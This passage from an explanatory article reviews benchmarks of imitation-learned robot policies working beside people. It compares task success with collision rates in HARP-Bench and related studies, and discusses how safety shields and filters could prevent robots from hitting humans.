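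Handovers were harder still. No learned policy delivered an object to the person's hand or took a kitchen knife from her. When she offered a small, harmless object, the best policies took it and put it on a plate in 2 per cent of episodes.

But the policies also did badly when the person's activity was irrelevant. In the co-presence tasks, π0 scored 31 per cent and the no-intent expert scored 97 per cent, so a large part of the difficulty is in finding, grasping and placing objects. The small differences in the table may also be due to chance in training, because the 100 episodes per task vary the test conditions but do not show how much a policy would change if the team retrained it.

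In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained ACT on one task at a time. Policies trained without a person succeeded in 42 per cent of episodes when they worked alone. The same policies succeeded in 14 per cent of episodes when a person worked nearby, 10 per cent when the person helped and 5 per cent when the person interrupted. Training on demonstrations with the matching human activity raised these figures to 19, 18 and 8 per cent. Both kinds of training used the same number of demonstrations, so the improvement did not come from more data. The improvement was small, and the policies still failed in most episodes.

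### Why the most successful policy was not the safest

Zhou and colleagues measured how often the robot hit the person, how close it came, and how much of the time it was within 10 centimetres of her.

| Controller | Success | Episodes with a collision | Closest approach (average) | Time within 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-state expert | 99% | 0% | 15.8 cm | 5.7% |
| No-intent expert | 48% | 29.9% | 12.6 cm | 9.4% |
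| ACT | 10% | 10.2% | 13.3 cm | 8.0% |
| Diffusion Policy | 9% | 17.4% | 12.0 cm | 9.5% |
| π0 | 19% | 20.7% | 9.5 cm | 8.8% |
| SmolVLA | 6% | 21.4% | 10.4 cm | 9.3% |

π0 succeeded almost twice as often as ACT but also hit the person twice as often. This is possible even though every collision counts as a failure, because most failures had nothing to do with collisions. ACT failed without touching the person in 79 per cent of episodes, and π0 did so in 61 per cent. A policy that never gets as far as the shared bowl scores badly on the task but does not hit the hand that is reaching for it. π0 may have had more collisions partly because it got further into its tasks.

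This cannot be the whole explanation, because SmolVLA had the lowest success rate and the highest collision rate. The full-state expert did best on both success and safety, so a robot does not have to give up one for the other.

Policies that complete their tasks can also be unsafe when no people are present. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked simulated robots for hazards such as excessive contact force, tilted cups and displaced objects. Fifteen policies completed more than 90 per cent of their tabletop tasks but broke at least one safety rule in 18 to 28 per cent of their episodes. One newer model succeeded about 25 percentage points more often than an older one but followed the safety rules less often.

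#### What the safety measures leave out

Zhou and colleagues chose the 10-centimetre threshold in HARP-Bench themselves, and no standard prescribes it. A hand moving at 2 metres per second covers that distance in 0.05 seconds, far too quickly for most arms to stop. A robot that always stayed 11 centimetres away could have a perfect score on this measure and still be dangerous. Handovers, however, require the robot to come close, and even the full-state expert spent some time within 10 centimetres of the person.

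The benchmark also simplifies contact. It counts a collision when the robot's links touch the person's body but does not measure force, so a light brush counts as much as a hard blow. The distance calculation covers the robot's own links, so it would apparently miss a cut from a knife in the gripper.

#### What went wrong in the failed episodes

According to Zhou and colleagues, between 60 and 66 per cent of the learned policies' failures were manipulation or recovery problems. Collisions accounted for another 22 to 27 per cent. Most of the rest were errors of intent, such as choosing the wrong object or ignoring a cue.

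The figure for collisions does not fit all the policies. ACT failed in about 90 per cent of episodes and hit the person in 10 per cent, so collisions can explain only about 11 per cent of its failures. The same calculation gives 19 per cent for Diffusion Policy, 23 per cent for SmolVLA and 25 per cent for π0. The paper does not explain the difference.

The small share of intent errors could also be misleading, because "recovery" includes failures after the person has moved an object or changed the task. A robot that keeps reaching for where a bowl used to be could be counted as a recovery failure. The breakdown shows that collisions were not the main problem, but it does not separate poor grasping from failure to follow what the person had done.

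### Thirty trials with a real arm

Zhou and colleagues also tested ACT policies on a real xArm, a small commercial robot arm. The robot had to move objects from a table into a bin. In one version, a person put one of the objects in the bin, and in another, a person inspected or held an object that the robot needed. All the training data came from the simulator, and the team ran 30 trials in each setting.

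| Training data | Robot alone | Person helps | Person interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations without a person | 40% | 13% | 0% |
| Demonstrations with the matching human activity | Not tested | 33% | 0% |

As in simulation, the robot did much worse with an active person. When the person helped, matched training raised its successes from 4 to 10 out of 30 trials. This improvement is tentative, because a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in eight if the training made no difference. When the person interrupted, the policy never completed the task, whichever demonstrations it had trained on, although 30 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10 per cent.

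This test measured success but not safety. The team left out the co-presence condition because its equipment could not measure the distance between person and robot precisely enough. The results therefore do not show whether matched training made the robot less likely to hit someone.

### Teaching a robot to yield

The low scores in HARP-Bench are not an upper limit for imitation learning. For *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded over 10,000 demonstrations in which a person shared a workspace with a real two-armed robot. Operators controlled the robot remotely and had to pull its arms back whenever a collision was about to happen. In an early version of one task, operators only paused the robot, and the policy trained on those demonstrations often hit the person.

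The team trained π0.5, a successor to π0, on about 200 demonstrations for each of six tasks. The robot completed an average of 76 per cent of its 20 trials per task. In two of the tasks, sorting waste and packing boxes, it worked alongside a person doing a separate job. The person's arm entered the robot's working area 92 times while the robot was busy there, and the robot backed away every time. It still failed in 35 per cent of the waste-sorting trials and 15 per cent of the packing trials, so learning to yield did not make it reliable at handling objects.

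These results are not directly comparable with those from HARP-Bench. Song and colleagues used a newer model, recorded demonstrations on the real robot and trained a separate policy for each task. They also kept the objects close to their training positions, and one familiar operator followed a prescribed sequence. Average success fell to 64 per cent with two people who were not in the training data.

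Yielding can also fail in new situations. With two people at the table, the robot avoided a collision in 44 of 46 conflicts. Both collisions happened when the two people moved at the same time, which never occurred in the training data. A shield that checked the space around both people would not need a demonstration of that situation.

### What a shield could have fixed

Zhou and colleagues did not test a shield, so any claim about how one would have affected their results is an inference. π0 hit the person in 21 per cent of episodes, so a shield that turned all of these into successes would have raised its success rate from 19 to at most about 40 per cent. If those episodes had succeeded only as often as the others, the rate would have been about 23 per cent.

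Tests on real robots show that a shield need not reduce success, even though it could interrupt useful movements. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) added a shield to imitation-learned policies on a Franka arm. Like Thumm and Althoff's shield, theirs brakes the arm along its intended path, but it permits low-energy contact in tasks that require touch.

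The robot sorted blocks while a person took others from the same table, it took blocks from a moving hand, and it put a fork into a mouth. In the feeding trials that were counted, a printed face with a cut-out mouth replaced the person. Across 30 trials in each setting, average success was 79 per cent without the shield and 80 per cent with it. The robot broke the safety conditions in 56 per cent of time steps without the shield and in none with it. A violation means that harmful contact was possible under the assumed limits on movement, not that the robot hit someone.

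Task success also depends on how a shield intervenes. In the sorting task, a filter based on control barrier functions pushed the arm away from the person, often into positions that the demonstrations had not covered. The robot succeeded in 43 per cent of trials with this filter, compared with 80 per cent with a shield that slowed the arm along its path.

Such filters can also raise task success. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) used one to protect the whole arm and any object in its gripper. In simulated scenes with obstacles, the filter raised π0.5's collision-avoidance rate from 23.1 to 91.2 per cent and increased its task success. The effect on success probably depends on whether the policy can continue from wherever the filter has moved the arm.

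Preventing a collision also requires less information than deciding what to do next. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026), a large model interprets images and instructions, and a much smaller network chooses the final movement using simple measurements such as distances to obstacles. The researchers can check the small network for unsafe choices without verifying the large one. This works because a robot can tell that moving forward would cause a collision without knowing why the obstacle is there.

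In the co-presence tasks of HARP-Bench, that information might be enough to prevent most collisions, though the robot would still drop or miss objects. In the contribution tasks, a shield could keep the arm away from the person's hand, but it would not help the robot detect that she had already packed one of the shoes.

A shield might help more during an interruption, because it would hold the arm back while the person inspected an object. To continue afterwards, the policy would have to observe the scene again, detect that she had finished and find the object in its new position. The real arm never completed its task after an interruption.

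A shield that prevents all contact could interfere with handovers. The full-state expert came within 16 centimetres of the person on average. At that distance, a robot with the braking limits of Thumm and Althoff's simulated arm could move at only about a quarter of its top speed, assuming the person's hand may approach at 2 metres per second. With a shield that permits gentle contact, the robot would still have to detect when the person was offering the object and when she was ready to let go.
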